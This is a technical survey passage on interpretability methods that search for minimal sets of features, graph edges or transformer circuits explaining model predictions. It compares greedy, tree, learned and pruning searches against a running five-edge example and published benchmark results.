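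The best possible rule for the correlated pair has an error rate of about 14%, so the beam search probably found this pair in most but not all of the 50 simulations. It can find the pair only if one of the two features is among the top five at the first step, which is largely a matter of chance because neither is informative alone. This is likely with ten features but would be unlikely with a thousand.

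A search can also escape a bad choice by starting with a complete set and exchanging some of its members. Suppose we start with {c, d, g}, the top three edges by lone gain, which score 5. None of the six possible one-edge swaps raises the score. Replacing c or d with a or b leaves it at 5, and replacing g lowers it to 3, so a search that accepts only improvements stops. If the search can swap two edges at once, it can replace d and g with a and b to get {a, b, c}, which scores 7.

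Whether one-for-one swaps find the best triple depends on the starting set and the rule for ties. From {a, c, g}, which also scores 5, replacing g with b reaches the best triple in one swap. A search that allows swaps with no gain could also reach it from {c, d, g} by first moving to {a, c, g}. Larger exchanges take many more runs. With ten edges chosen from 50, there are 400 one-for-one swaps but 35,100 two-for-two exchanges, and a synergy among three edges could require exchanging three at a time.

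### When greedy search is safe

Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that if v is monotone and submodular, forward greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible gain over v(∅) for a set of k edges. The function v is monotone if adding an edge never lowers it, and submodular if it has diminishing returns, meaning that an edge's gain never increases as the set it joins grows.

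To prove this, let S be the current greedy set and T the best set of k edges. By monotonicity, adding all of T to S would give a score of at least v(T). By diminishing returns, the combined gain is at most the sum of the edges' separate gains, so at least one edge in T must close 1/k or more of the gap between v(S) and v(T). Greedy search chooses an edge that is at least as good. After k steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap, which is less than 1/e.

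Redundancy is compatible with this guarantee, because d's gain falls from 3 to 0 once c is present. If the example contained only c, d and g, greedy search would find the best set at every size. Synergy breaks the second condition, because b's gain rises from 0 to 4 once a is present. Greedy search still gets 5 out of 7 at k = 3 in the example, but only because the synergy is small. If a and b were worth 40 together instead of 4, greedy search would still choose c and g first, and its pair would score 5 while the best pair would score 40. A larger synergy can bring the ratio of greedy search's score to the best score as close to zero as we like.

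In 2011, Das and Kempe extended the guarantee to functions that violate diminishing returns only mildly. Their bound is 1 − e^(−γ), where γ is the smallest ratio of the sum of the edges' separate gains to their joint gain over the relevant sets. For a and b, the separate gains add up to 0 and the joint gain is 4, so γ is 0 and the bound is also 0, which provides no guarantee.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. When edges have additive effects on a logit, their effects on the probability show increasing returns at the lower end of the S-shaped curve, but greedy search still finds the best set, as sorting does. Errors in the search come from synergy between particular edges.

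### Searches over input features

*Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck, 2021) uses beam search to find a set of features that keeps a prediction likely when the other features are unknown. It defines v(S) as the average prediction when the features in S keep their values and the others vary according to their distribution given S. The method looks for the set of at most k features with the highest v(S). If several sets tie, it chooses the one whose feature values are most common in the data.

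One might prefer to maximise the probability that the predicted class stays the same, but this is very hard to calculate exactly, even for simple models. A high average prediction puts a lower bound on that probability. Suppose a classifier predicts "yes" when its output is above 0.5, the output can't exceed 1, and the average is 0.9. Completions that lead to "no" have outputs of at most 0.5, and the others have outputs of at most 1, so at least 80% of the completions must lead to "yes" for the average to reach 0.9.

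With n features, the search calculates the average at most n × k × b times. For an image of 784 pixels, a limit (k) of 30 and a beam width (b) of five, that is at most 117,600 calculations. In a test on 50 images of handwritten 3s and 5s, each explanation took 347 seconds on average, using 16 processor threads. The researchers compared their method with Anchors, which also looks for features that keep the class the same when others vary, but tests this on locally altered inputs instead of using a model of the data.

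Anchors explanations were meant to keep the class the same at least 95% of the time, but they did so only 66% of the time when the researchers filled in the missing pixels from their model of the data. Beam search achieved 86% with the same number of pixels and 99% with ten. Part of this advantage comes from using the same data model for the search and the test. On census data with 11 features, both methods achieved 97% to 98%, using two features on average.

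The method also requires a classifier whose average prediction can be calculated efficiently, such as the decision forests in these experiments. Because the method fills in missing features from their conditional distribution, it can choose a feature the classifier ignores if that feature predicts others the classifier uses.

Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* that plain greedy search can overlook two features that matter only together. To address this, their method, Greedy-AS, scores each unchosen feature by its average gain when it joins the chosen set along with a random selection of the other unchosen features. This average is a Banzhaf value, which resembles the Shapley value but gives every selection the same weight. The researchers estimate it by fitting a linear function to a sample of selections.

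In the five-edge example, the averages start at 2 for a, b and g, and 1.5 for c and d. If ties go to the edge that comes first alphabetically, the search adds a. Edge b's average then rises to 4, because a is now always present, so the search adds b next. It has now found the synergy that plain greedy search missed. But it then adds g, whose average is 2, instead of c, whose average is 1.5. It therefore scores 6 at k = 3, no better than the static Shapley ranking.

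The mistake comes from ignoring the size limit. The average for c is computed as if d will be present half the time, but with only one place left, c and d can't both be included. Measuring the plain gain at the last step would give 3 for c and 2 for g, and so find the best triple. The linear fit also reintroduces additivity. Each step accounts for interactions with the features already chosen, but still gives each unchosen feature a single score.

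Hsieh and colleagues changed feature values rather than removing features in the usual way. They looked for at most K features such that, when these stay fixed, changing the prediction requires the largest possible change to the others. They also searched for features where a small change is enough. Each evaluation requires an adversarial attack, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that alters the predicted class, so it takes more computation than a single run of the model.

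Greedy-AS was designed for these two targets and, as expected, did best on both for handwritten digits, photographs and questions from Yahoo! Answers. A more independent test adds features in order of importance and measures the area under the curve of the model's score. On the digits, Greedy-AS scored 271 and the next-best method scored 229. In the reverse test, which removes features and where a lower score is better, SHAP did better on photographs, with 143 against 220 for Greedy-AS.

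These results don't show how much searching itself helps. The tests filled in missing features with random values, whereas SHAP and integrated gradients used zero as their baseline. Both did much better when Hsieh and colleagues moved the test's baseline closer to zero. Greedy-AS remained among the best methods across baselines, but this may be because it doesn't use a baseline rather than because it updates its scores as it chooses features.

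Chen, Song, Wainwright and Jordan introduced L2X, short for "learning to explain", in 2018. It trains two networks together. The first selects k features from each input, and the second predicts the original model's output from those features alone. Training maximises a lower bound on the mutual information between the selected features and the original model's output. After training, explaining an input takes only one pass through the first network instead of a separate search.

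L2X's objective scores whole sets, but its selection step is closer to a ranking. The first network gives each feature one weight. During training it draws k features independently according to these weights, and afterwards it keeps the k with the highest weights. Like GNNExplainer's independent probabilities, these weights can't express a choice of exactly one of two interchangeable features. The first network can also encode the class in its choice of features. If it always selects one corner of an image for a 3 and another for an 8, the second network can infer the class from the position alone, even if both corners are blank.

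In a related design, one network selects features and another predicts from them. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, gives an example in which the selected set isn't sufficient. Camburu also points out that a single prediction often has more than one correct feature-based explanation, which affects every search in this section. In the five-edge example, {a, b, c} and {a, b, d} are equally good, and a search that returns one of them doesn't show that the other exists.

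### SubgraphX

The best-known search method for graphs is SubgraphX, from Yuan and colleagues. It looks for the connected subgraph with the highest Shapley value, within a limit on the number of nodes. The subgraph counts as a single player and each node outside it as another, so the score is the average gain from adding the subgraph to different selections of the outside nodes.

The search uses Monte Carlo tree search. The root of the tree is the whole graph, and each branch removes one node. At each step down the tree, the algorithm adds the average score of earlier paths through each branch to a bonus, which is larger for branches with a high immediate score and few visits, and follows the branch with the highest total. When the subgraph is small enough, the algorithm scores it and updates the average for every branch on the path. After a fixed number of paths, it returns the best subgraph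 found at the end of any path.

Scoring the subgraphs takes most of the computation. Computing exact Shapley values would require running the model with every selection of nodes outside the subgraph, so SubgraphX samples selections, and draws them only from nodes within as many steps of the subgraph as the GNN has layers. Suppose a molecule has 30 atoms, the search removes one atom at a time until six remain, each step offers ten possible removals, and each score uses 100 samples with two runs of the model per sample. The first path alone still requires 24 × 10 × 100 × 2 = 48,000 runs. This helps explain why SubgraphX was about 3,000 times slower than EiG-Search on molecules.

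Yuan and colleagues considered using the model's output for the subgraph alone, v(S), but rejected it because it doesn't capture interactions with the rest of the graph. However, the set with the highest Shapley value isn't always the best one to keep. If we treat the five edges of the example as players and ignore connectivity, the pair {a, g} has a Shapley value of 4, because edge b is present half the time and makes edge a useful. But {a, g} scores only 2 by itself. The best pair, {c, g}, scores 5 by itself but has a Shapley value of only 3.5. At k = 3, even a perfect search for the highest Shapley value would choose {a, b, g}, which scores 6, although the best set of three scores 7.

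Results also depend on the size limit, because only subgraphs at the end of a path can become the explanation. *From Text to Graph* (2025), which applies SubgraphX to graphs built from sentences, warns that with poor settings the method can return subgraphs nearly as large as the original graph. *SliceGX* (2025) gives results for SubgraphX on only four of its six datasets. On those four, removing the explanation lowered the model's output by 0.23 to 0.70 on average.

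In September 2026, *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* compared SubgraphX with a new method that uses the same search algorithm and number of search paths, but adds nodes to a small subgraph instead of removing them from the full graph. The new method was faster at small size limits, as expected, since its paths are then short. Its explanations were more faithful on MUTAG at every size limit and on the synthetic dataset BA-2Motif at the larger limits. On the protein dataset, the advantage was too small to be conclusive.

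Faithfulness was the average of two measures, how much the prediction changes when the explanation is removed and how well the explanation alone preserves the prediction. The new method searches directly for explanations that score high on this average, while SubgraphX searches for ones with high Shapley values. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of searching for what the test measures more than it shows any weakness in tree search.

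### Adding edges in sequence

RC-Explainer, the method of Wang, Wu and colleagues, learns to perform a forward search. At each step, a network chooses the next edge based on the edges already chosen, the graph and the predicted class. The reward for adding edge e to the set S is

p(N) × log[p(S ∪ {e}) / p(S)] + 1 if the larger set yields the original class, or − 1 if it doesn't,

where p is the model's probability for that class and N is the set of all edges. In the molecule described earlier, if p(N) is close to 1, adding the second nitrogen–oxygen bond earns about log(0.95/0.72) + 1 = 1.28. Adding the carbon–carbon bond to the nitrogen–carbon bond earns log(0.35/0.31) − 1 = −0.88.

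Training uses reinforcement learning on many graphs, and increases the probability of choices that earned high rewards. The user sets the explanation's size as a share of the edges. Wang, Wu and colleagues measured how often the GNN predicted the same class from the explanation alone, using 10% of the edges:

| Dataset | RC-Explainer | Best of six other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity (molecules) | 98.6% | 86.8% |
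| REDDIT-MULTI-5K (discussion networks) | 47.2% | 30.0% |
| Visual Genome (objects in images) | 97.6% | 89.4% |

The six other methods, including GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, all rank edges or nodes by individual scores. However, the +1 or −1 in RC-Explainer's reward depends on exactly what this test measures. The comparison also left out plain greedy search, so it doesn't show whether a learned search does better than a greedy one. An average molecule in this dataset has 31 bonds, so choosing 10% of them greedily would take only about 118 runs of the model.

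RC-Explainer has to score every remaining edge at each step, which slows it down on larger graphs, where learning should save more time. It took 0.68 seconds per molecule and 23.8 seconds per discussion network, which has about 595 edges on average. GNNExplainer took 2.6 seconds per molecule and 2.1 seconds per discussion network.

On one molecule with two nitro groups, the search first selected one nitrogen–oxygen bond from each group and only then completed the groups. This order suggests that a second bond in the same group added less than a first bond in the other group. If there were strong synergy within a group, we would expect the search to complete one group first.

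Building an explanation up from no edges also means running the GNN on tiny graphs unlike those it saw in training. Wang, Wu and colleagues show two failures of this kind on Visual Genome. In one, the edge for "surfboard on water" was nearly enough to recover the prediction "surfing", but RC-Explainer then added "footprint on sand", which wasn't connected to the first edge. They suggest that such additions explain why the share of recovered predictions fell steeply between explanations with 10% and 20% of the edges.

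*GISExplainer* (Xian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also adds edges one at a time, but scores a subgraph by the strength of the interactions inside it. It explains the predicted label of a single node, starting at that node and extending the subgraph along adjacent edges. For each group of two or more connected edges, it calculates the Shapley value of the group as one player and subtracts its members' individual Shapley values. The subgraph's score is the sum of the absolute values of these differences. The subgraph has no size limit, and the search stops when the score falls or no adjacent edges remain.

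This objective rewards interaction whether or not the interaction raises the prediction. The table compares the objective with v and with the Shapley value that SubgraphX uses for four pairs in the five-edge example, again ignoring connectivity.

| Pair | v | Shapley value as one player | Interaction strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| a and g | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| c and d | 3 | 3 | 3 |
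| c and g | 5 | 3.5 | 0 |

The best pair to keep, {c, g}, has an interaction strength of zero, while {c, d} gets 3 even though one of its edges is redundant. Xian and colleagues deliberately count both kinds of interaction, arguing that groups with a negative effect are also part of how the model works. Their approach may work for describing the interactions in a graph, but that is a different goal from finding the best k edges.

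The computation can grow exponentially with the number of edges in the subgraph. Considering only connected groups reduced the average time on Cora, a network of scientific papers, from 48,242 seconds to 3,154, which is still more than 50 minutes. On PubMed, a larger network, the average was 6,420 seconds.

Xian and colleagues tested the method on 20 nodes per dataset and measured how far the predicted probability fell when they removed the explanation. For a two-layer GCN on Cora, it fell by 18 percentage points for GISExplainer and 9 for SubgraphX. But GISExplainer's explanations contained about 15% of the available edges and SubgraphX's about 9%, so some of the difference may come from size. The comparison is fairer on CiteSeer, where both methods kept about 13% to 15% of the edges and the probability fell by 15 points for GISExplainer and 10 for SubgraphX. These tests didn't measure whether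 the explanation alone was enough to preserve the prediction.

### Grouping edges before scoring them

SeeExplainer, the July 2026 method of Chen and colleagues, deals with synergy by treating neighbouring edges as a unit. For a graph with n nodes, it selects the √n nodes with the most connections and groups every other node with a nearby selected node. It then splits a group in two if the edge-to-node ratios of the two halves add up to more than that of the whole group, and repeats this until no split meets the condition. The groups become the nodes of a smaller graph, joined by the edges that run between them.

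The method then deletes each group and each connecting edge separately. It keeps those whose deletion lowers the model's output by more than the average drop from deleting a single edge of the original graph. This threshold replaces the size limit. The method needs roughly one model run per original edge plus one per group, so it takes far less computation than SubgraphX.

SeeExplainer can detect a synergy within a group, but this second stage again assumes additivity because it scores the groups one at a time, as an ordinary deletion ranking scores edges. The grouping also depends only on the shape of the graph, not on the model. It might put a and b together if they are bonds of the same functional group, but if c and d are copies of the same evidence in different parts of a molecule, they will usually be in different groups.

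Suppose {a, b} is a group and c, d and g are connecting edges. The average deletion score for single edges is (4 + 4 + 0 + 0 + 2)/5 = 2, so an edge or group has to score more than 2 to be included. Only {a, b} does, so the explanation contains only that group and scores 4 out of a possible 9. It omits c and d because each makes the other unnecessary, and g because it scores exactly 2.

SeeExplainer outscored EiG-Search in 20 tests, but those tests didn't include SubgraphX, RC-Explainer or GISExplainer, so they don't show whether grouping edges works better than searching directly for a set.

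Chen and colleagues also tested each explanation using only its groups or only its connecting edges. On MUTAG with a GIN, the full explanation scored 64, while the two parts scored 16 and 12. In 11 of the 20 tests, the full explanation scored higher than the two parts' scores added together, and they interpret this as evidence that the method captures synergy.

But their measure, v(S) − v(N∖S), can produce this pattern without any synergy. In a graph with two additive edges worth 2 each, the pair scores 4 − 0 = 4, and each edge alone scores 2 − 2 = 0. The scores are the same if the edges are purely synergistic, worth 4 together and nothing apart.

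## Choosing circuits when components depend on one another

In a transformer, edges often interact because they lead into the same component. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) sort these interactions into three kinds of gate in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. In an AND gate, the receiving component is active only if all of its incoming edges carry their normal values. In an OR gate, one edge carrying its normal value is enough. In an ADDER gate, the edges' separate contributions add up.

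A single ReLU unit can implement an AND, an OR or a sum. Suppose two attention heads each send it the value 1, and removing a head's edge changes that value to 0. The unit's total input x is then 0, 1 or 2. The function ReLU(x − 1) is an AND because it outputs 1 only if both edges are present. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is an OR because it outputs 1 if at least one is present. ReLU(x) returns the sum.

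In the five-edge example, a and b form an AND gate, c and d form an OR gate, and g belongs to an ADDER gate. No single gate describes an edge that raises the score in one context and lowers it in another, as in parity.

### What noising and denoising can detect

Noising patches an edge's corrupted value into a normal run, and denoising patches its normal value into a corrupted run. In the example, the two operations change the score by these amounts:

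| Edge | Gate | Loss from noising it | Gain from denoising it |
|---|---|---|---|
| a or b | AND | 4 | 0 |
| c or d | OR | 0 | 3 |
| g | ADDER | 2 | 2 |

Most circuit searches use noising. Noising edges one at a time gives the deletion scores from the earlier comparison of rankings, which miss OR gates. Denoising them one at a time gives the lone gains from that comparison, which miss AND gates.

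Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, had already made this point about AND and OR. They describe noising as a test of what is necessary and denoising as a test of what is sufficient, and warn that denoising a whole component can hide the role of everything upstream of it. In their invented example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Noising the head, the neuron or either word breaks the completion. Denoising the neuron alone restores it, because the neuron's normal value already reflects the information the head copied.

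### Two different smallest circuits

Chen, Yang and colleagues call a circuit faithful if the output barely changes when every edge outside the circuit is corrupted. They call it complete if the output changes as much as possible when the circuit's own edges are corrupted and the rest of the model is left intact. The smallest circuit of each kind follows from how the gates work:

- An AND gate needs all its edges to work, but losing one is enough to break it. A faithful circuit must therefore include every AND edge, while a complete one needs only one per gate.
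- An OR gate works with one edge, and breaks only when it loses them all. A faithful circuit needs one edge per gate, while a complete one needs every edge.
- Each edge of an ADDER gate makes its own contribution, so both circuits need all of them.

In the example, the smallest faithful circuits are {a, b, c, g} and {a, b, d, g}, each of which scores 9 by itself. The smallest complete circuits are {a, c, d, g} and {b, c, d, g}. Removing either from the model leaves a score of 0, but each scores only 5 by itself.

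Which edges belong in a small explanation therefore depends on its purpose. The shortest account of how the model reaches its answer can leave out d. An explanation meant for disabling the behaviour has to include d but can leave out b. A list of everything that takes part needs all five edges, and is closer to what completeness originally meant in circuit research. That definition requires the circuit and the full model to respond alike when any part of the circuit is removed from both. The circuit {a, b, c, g} fails this test because removing c lowers its score to 6, while the full model stays at 9.

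The result assumes that each gate feeds directly into the output. It also doesn't help when the size limit is too small to fit the whole faithful circuit. With k = 3, one still has to compare the gates' contributions to decide to drop edge g.

Chen, Yang and colleagues tested these ideas on GPT-2 Small with three search methods and three tasks: identifying indirect objects, completing a range of years, and agreement ("Many girls insulted themselves"). They compared noising alone with a combination of noising and denoising, for circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing a circuit found by the combination damaged performance more than removing one of the same size found by noising alone, as the theory predicts. The difference was largest for edge attribution patching.

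The combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising circuits on average, and the researchers acknowledge that this makes it hard to show that the combined circuits are better. But for edge attribution patching, adding the denoising scores to the noising scores clearly improved faithfulness. These sums still give each edge one fixed score, so part of the problem with OR gates can be fixed without choosing combinations. In the example, averaging the two columns of the table gives exactly the Shapley values, as it does whenever no interaction involves more than two edges.

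The researchers also used the two searches to label edges. They labeled an edge AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER if both did. In the indirect-object circuit, the AND gates mostly joined heads with different jobs, and the OR gates joined heads with the same job, as one would expect of backups. But the proportions depended on the search method. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of the three kinds, while Edge Pruning found far more ADDER edges, so the counts don't measure how common each gate is in the model.

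### ACDC and the order of removal

ACDC, an algorithm by Conmy and colleagues, starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each component, it patches one incoming edge and measures how much further the circuit's output moves from the full model's. The usual measure is KL divergence, which is 0 if two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. If the increase is below a threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently. It then tests the next edge in the circuit that remains.

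This is a backward search, but it takes less computation than the backward greedy search described earlier because ACDC visits each edge once, while greedy search compares all the remaining edges before each removal. ACDC's result therefore depends on the order in which it visits the edges. In the five-edge example, suppose we measure the drop in v and set the threshold to 1. If ACDC visits c before d, it removes c because v doesn't drop, then keeps d because removing it would now lower v by 3. If it visits d first, it removes d and keeps c. Either way it finds a smallest faithful circuit, but we can't tell from the output that the other copy exists.

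The order in which ACDC visits edges can also change the size of the circuit. Suppose a behaviour works if edge x is present, or if edges y and z are both present. If ACDC visits x first, it removes x and must keep both y and z. If it visits y first, it removes y and z and keeps only x.

The user sets the threshold rather than the size limit, and this affects which edges remain. In the five-edge example, a threshold of 2.5 leaves a, b and one of the copies c and d, the best possible triple. A threshold of 3.5 leaves only a and b, which score 4, although the best pair scores 5.

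### Edge Pruning

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, learn which edges to keep by adjusting them all together. Each edge has a mask z between 0 and 1, and carries

z × its normal value + (1 − z) × its value on the corrupted prompt.

Gradient descent adjusts the masks to keep the circuit's output close to the full model's, while a penalty pushes the share of removed edges towards a target. The target starts at zero and rises during training. At the end, the method rounds each mask to 0 or 1.

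The five-edge formula shows how joint training can account for interactions. If each letter is a mask between 0 and 1, the gradient of v = 4ab + 3c + 3d − 3cd + 2g is 4b for edge a and 3 − 3d for edge c. So a has a strong gradient when b is fully present, but c has none when d is fully present, and the penalty can then push c towards 0. As c falls, the gradient for d rises, which helps keep the penalty from removing the remaining copy too. A real network may not follow this formula when masks are between 0 and 1, but each edge's gradient still depends on the other masks.

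Bhaskar and colleagues compared Edge Pruning with ACDC and edge attribution patching on four tasks in GPT-2 Small. On indirect-object prompts with 30 different templates, Edge Pruning kept 1.2% of the edges and was as faithful as an ACDC circuit with 3.2%. The table gives each method's KL divergence and running time when about 96.6% of the edges were removed, leaving roughly 1,100. Assigning equal probability to the two names would give a divergence of about 0.69.

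| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time | KL, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 s | not run | not run |
| Edge attribution patching | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.78 | 12,260 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 0.20 | 3,042 s |

The differences were much smaller on a single-template version of the task and on a task about gendered pronouns. The comparison also used plain attribution patching, which is less accurate than EAP-IG, so some of the gap may come from poor gradient estimates rather than from scoring edges separately.

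Edge Pruning also worked on CodeLlama-13B, which has about 3.9 million edges at this level of detail. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and True". With written instructions, a circuit of 1,041 edges was 79% accurate, compared with 82% for the full model. With worked examples in the prompt, a circuit of 1,464 edges was 87% accurate, compared with 89% for the full model. The search needed 32 high-end GPUs, partly because the method stores every component's output separately instead of adding it to the residual stream.

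Joint training still chooses arbitrarily between backups, but the choice depends on the masks' starting values instead of the order in which edges are visited. Chen, Yang and colleagues ran each search with 30 random seeds and counted how many edges differed between pairs of circuits. For indirect-object circuits of 1,000 edges, adding denoising reduced the average difference by about 90 edges for Edge Pruning, 22 for ACDC and 5 for attribution patching.

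Shortlisting edges first can make the search faster. In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) used attribution patching to discard the lowest-scoring edges, then ran Edge Pruning on the rest. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, with about 94% of edges removed, this took 1,579 seconds, compared with 2,921 for Edge Pruning alone, and the KL divergence was practically the same (0.188 and 0.190).

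The researchers set the score threshold very low to avoid losing edges that matter mainly in combination. Attribution patching alone had lost some of the S-inhibition heads when the circuit was cut to a small size. These heads stop later heads from copying the wrong name. The hybrid method kept all four that the researchers looked for, but they tested it only on this task and model.

### Integer programming with fixed scores

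Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, replaced greedy circuit construction with an integer linear program. Each edge e has a fixed EAP-IG score a(e) and a variable xₑ that is 1 if the circuit includes the edge and 0 if it doesn't. The program maximises

the sum of a(e) × xₑ over all edges,

subject to a size limit and some rules about connections. The circuit must include the input and the output, and every other component it uses must have at least one incoming and one outgoing edge.

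The objective is additive. Unlike the program that ProxySPEX solves, it contains no products of edge variables, so it can't give a pair of edges a bonus for synergy or a penalty for redundancy. If c and d are parallel edges with the same high score, the objective counts both scores in full. The program does improve connectivity. The greedy method works backwards from the output and may never reach a high-scoring edge that lies behind a low-scoring one, whereas the program can accept the low-scoring edge to include the other. This handles one simple form of dependence, since an edge with no path to the output is useless, but that dependence comes from the shape of the graph, not from measured interactions.

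Nikankin and colleagues tested the program on GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and Gemma-2 2B, in six combinations of model and task. They used two measures from the MIB benchmark of Mueller and colleagues. CPR measures how high the circuits score (higher is better), and CMD measures how far their scores are from the intact model's (lower is better).

On the validation data, the program alone improved CMD in three of the six combinations and CPR in two. Nikankin and colleagues also tested a simpler change, which improved CPR in all six. They recalculated the scores on ten random resamples of the data and discarded edges whose scores weren't reliably positive or negative. The program's circuits had much higher total scores than the greedy method's, but they weren't significantly more faithful. The researchers conclude that the scores differ from the edges' true importance and that better scores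 might help. However, even with perfect measurements of single edges, the program would still choose circuits by adding up individual scores.

### Conditional Co-Ablation

A backup that is inactive in the intact model can't be found by any method that scores components only in that model. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove this with an example in which a backup and an irrelevant component have the same activation, the same gradient and the same effect when removed. Their method, CoAx, therefore starts with a known set of components, P, and measures every other component twice:

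score of u = size of u's effect after P has been removed − size of u's effect in the intact model.

In the five-edge example, we measure an edge's effect by how much v drops when we remove that edge. If P contains only c, removing d doesn't change v in the intact model but lowers it by 3 once c is gone, so d scores 3. The effects of a, b and g don't change, so they score 0. If P contains only a, b's effect falls from 4 to 0, so b scores −4. CoAx treats only positive scores as signs of a backup.

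The change in u's effect equals the sum of all the interactions between u and members of P, including those among three or more components. CoAx measures this total without calculating the separate terms and needs only about two runs per candidate on each prompt, but someone must supply P. Denoising also tests a component while others are disabled, but it starts with everything corrupted. CoAx removes only P and leaves the rest working.

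Gong and colleagues tested CoAx on attention heads in the indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 Small. Three heads, called name movers, normally copy the correct name to the output, and earlier researchers had identified eight backup heads. Removing the three name movers reduces the correct name's lead over the wrong one only slightly, from 2.57 to 2.29, because the backups' direct contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68.

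With the three name movers as the removed set P, CoAx separated the eight backups from the other 133 heads with an AUC of 0.941. The best score from the intact model reached 0.665, and measuring effects only after removal reached 0.758, so most of the improvement over the intact-model scores came from comparing the two states. A gradient-based version of this comparison reached 0.938, which suggests that measuring effects in both states matters more than using exact ablation. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUC fell to about 0.40, slightly worse than chance.

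They then added the eight highest-scoring heads to the circuit. They measured incompleteness as the difference between how much the circuit and the full model respond to losing the name movers. This difference fell from 0.47 to 0.24, but it was 0.50 when they added random heads instead. Choosing heads only by their effects after removal reduced it even further, to 0.18. Gong and colleagues still prefer CoAx because the effect of removing its heads on the output was more similar to that of removing the known backups.

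The evidence outside this circuit is weaker. In 11 of 12 other tests, CoAx scores agreed with a separate measure of how much each head compensates for the damage, but the average rank correlation across all 12 was only 0.12. Adding the heads CoAx selected worked better than adding random heads in each of eight other language models, and better than adding the next-strongest heads of the same type in five of them.

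Some circuits seem to have no second circuit that could replace them. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers removed a whole circuit from each of four models and ran EAP-IG again on what remained. They found almost nothing that could reproduce the behaviour. This is evidence against a compact, independent second circuit, but the test could miss backups like those in GPT-2. Those backups read from some of the same earlier heads as the name movers, so removing the whole circuit would disable them too.

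Even without backups, there may be no single circuit to find. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) presents evidence that different prompt templates for the indirect-object task lead to systematically different circuits.

### The reply from defenders of simple scores

Defenders of simple scores usually argue that they need little computation and do well in broad comparisons. With 200 examples, attribution patching took 21 seconds, Edge Pruning took 46 minutes, and ACDC took more than five hours. With 100,000 examples, ACDC could not run, and Edge Pruning was faster than attribution patching. But attribution patching gained nothing from the extra examples, so there was little reason to run it on so many.

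The MIB benchmark covers four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B, and four kinds of task. Mueller and colleagues found that EAP-IG performed best on average. UGS, which learns all the masks jointly, was no better. Its CMD was 0.03 on both indirect-object tests and 0.20 on multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5, compared with 0.03, 0.02 and 0.08 for EAP-IG. They ran UGS on only these three combinations of model and task because it needed too much memory for the larger models.

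Measuring the exact effect of patching each edge also did poorly in Qwen-2.5, with a CMD of 0.49 on indirect objects. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons: the method was so slow that they used fewer examples, and the effects of patching edges one at a time may not predict what happens when many are patched together.

Later entries improved on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports CPR scores on private test data, and some of these scores appear below. One team started Edge Pruning from EAP-IG scores, then averaged the result with three gradient-based scores.

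| Method | GPT-2, indirect objects | Qwen-2.5, indirect objects | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| Average of three gradient scores | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 |
| Edge Pruning started from EAP-IG | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 |
| Average of all four | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |

Joint training helped most on GPT-2. On the indirect-object task in Qwen-2.5, averaging the three gradient scores did better than Edge Pruning and as well as the full combination. The results support using simple scores as a starting point, but they don't show that interactions are unimportant.

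The benchmark is also a weak test of small circuits, because it gives most of its weight to large ones. Circuits with at least half the model's edges get half the weight. A method whose circuits had zero faithfulness up to 5% of the edges and perfect faithfulness from 10% upwards would still have a CMD of about 0.07, better than several published scores. In GPT-2 Small, that method would have found no working circuit of 1,600 edges or fewer.

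In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of CPR. They add that CPR has no upper limit, so a very high score at one circuit size can hide poor results at others.

Arora and colleagues' own method led the MIB leaderboard in September 2026, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. It gives each edge one score but learns all the scores jointly. At each training step, it picks a size limit k at random, keeps roughly the top k edges, and adjusts the scores to improve the resulting circuit. Training therefore accounts for how edges work together, although the result is still a single ranking. Part of the method's lead may come from training on the same difference between answers that CPR measures, but they also report strong results on a measure that gives more weight to small circuits.

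In the five-edge example, the scores of the best sets for k = 1 to 4 add up to 24. Sorting by Shapley value gives a total of at most 19. The ranking c, a, b, g reaches 22, and no ranking does better, because g is in the best pair but not in the best triple.

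## Proving that a set is the smallest that suffices

All the methods so far judge a set by running the model on a limited number of inputs. A set that passes those tests may still fail on an input nobody tried, and a search that returns eight features doesn't show that five would be too few. Researchers in formal explainability want proof on both points, especially in safety-critical uses.

Here, a set of features is sufficient if the prediction stays the same as long as those features keep their values, whatever the others do within a stated range. With a radius of ε, for example, each of the other features can move up or down by at most ε. This is stricter than the beam search described earlier, which only aims to keep a prediction likely on average.

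Such a range contains infinitely many inputs, so the proof has to come from a verifier, a program that calculates upper and lower limits on each neuron's value over the whole range. If the limits are too loose to settle the question, the verifier splits the range into smaller pieces. Verification is NP-hard, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

### Two meanings of "minimal"

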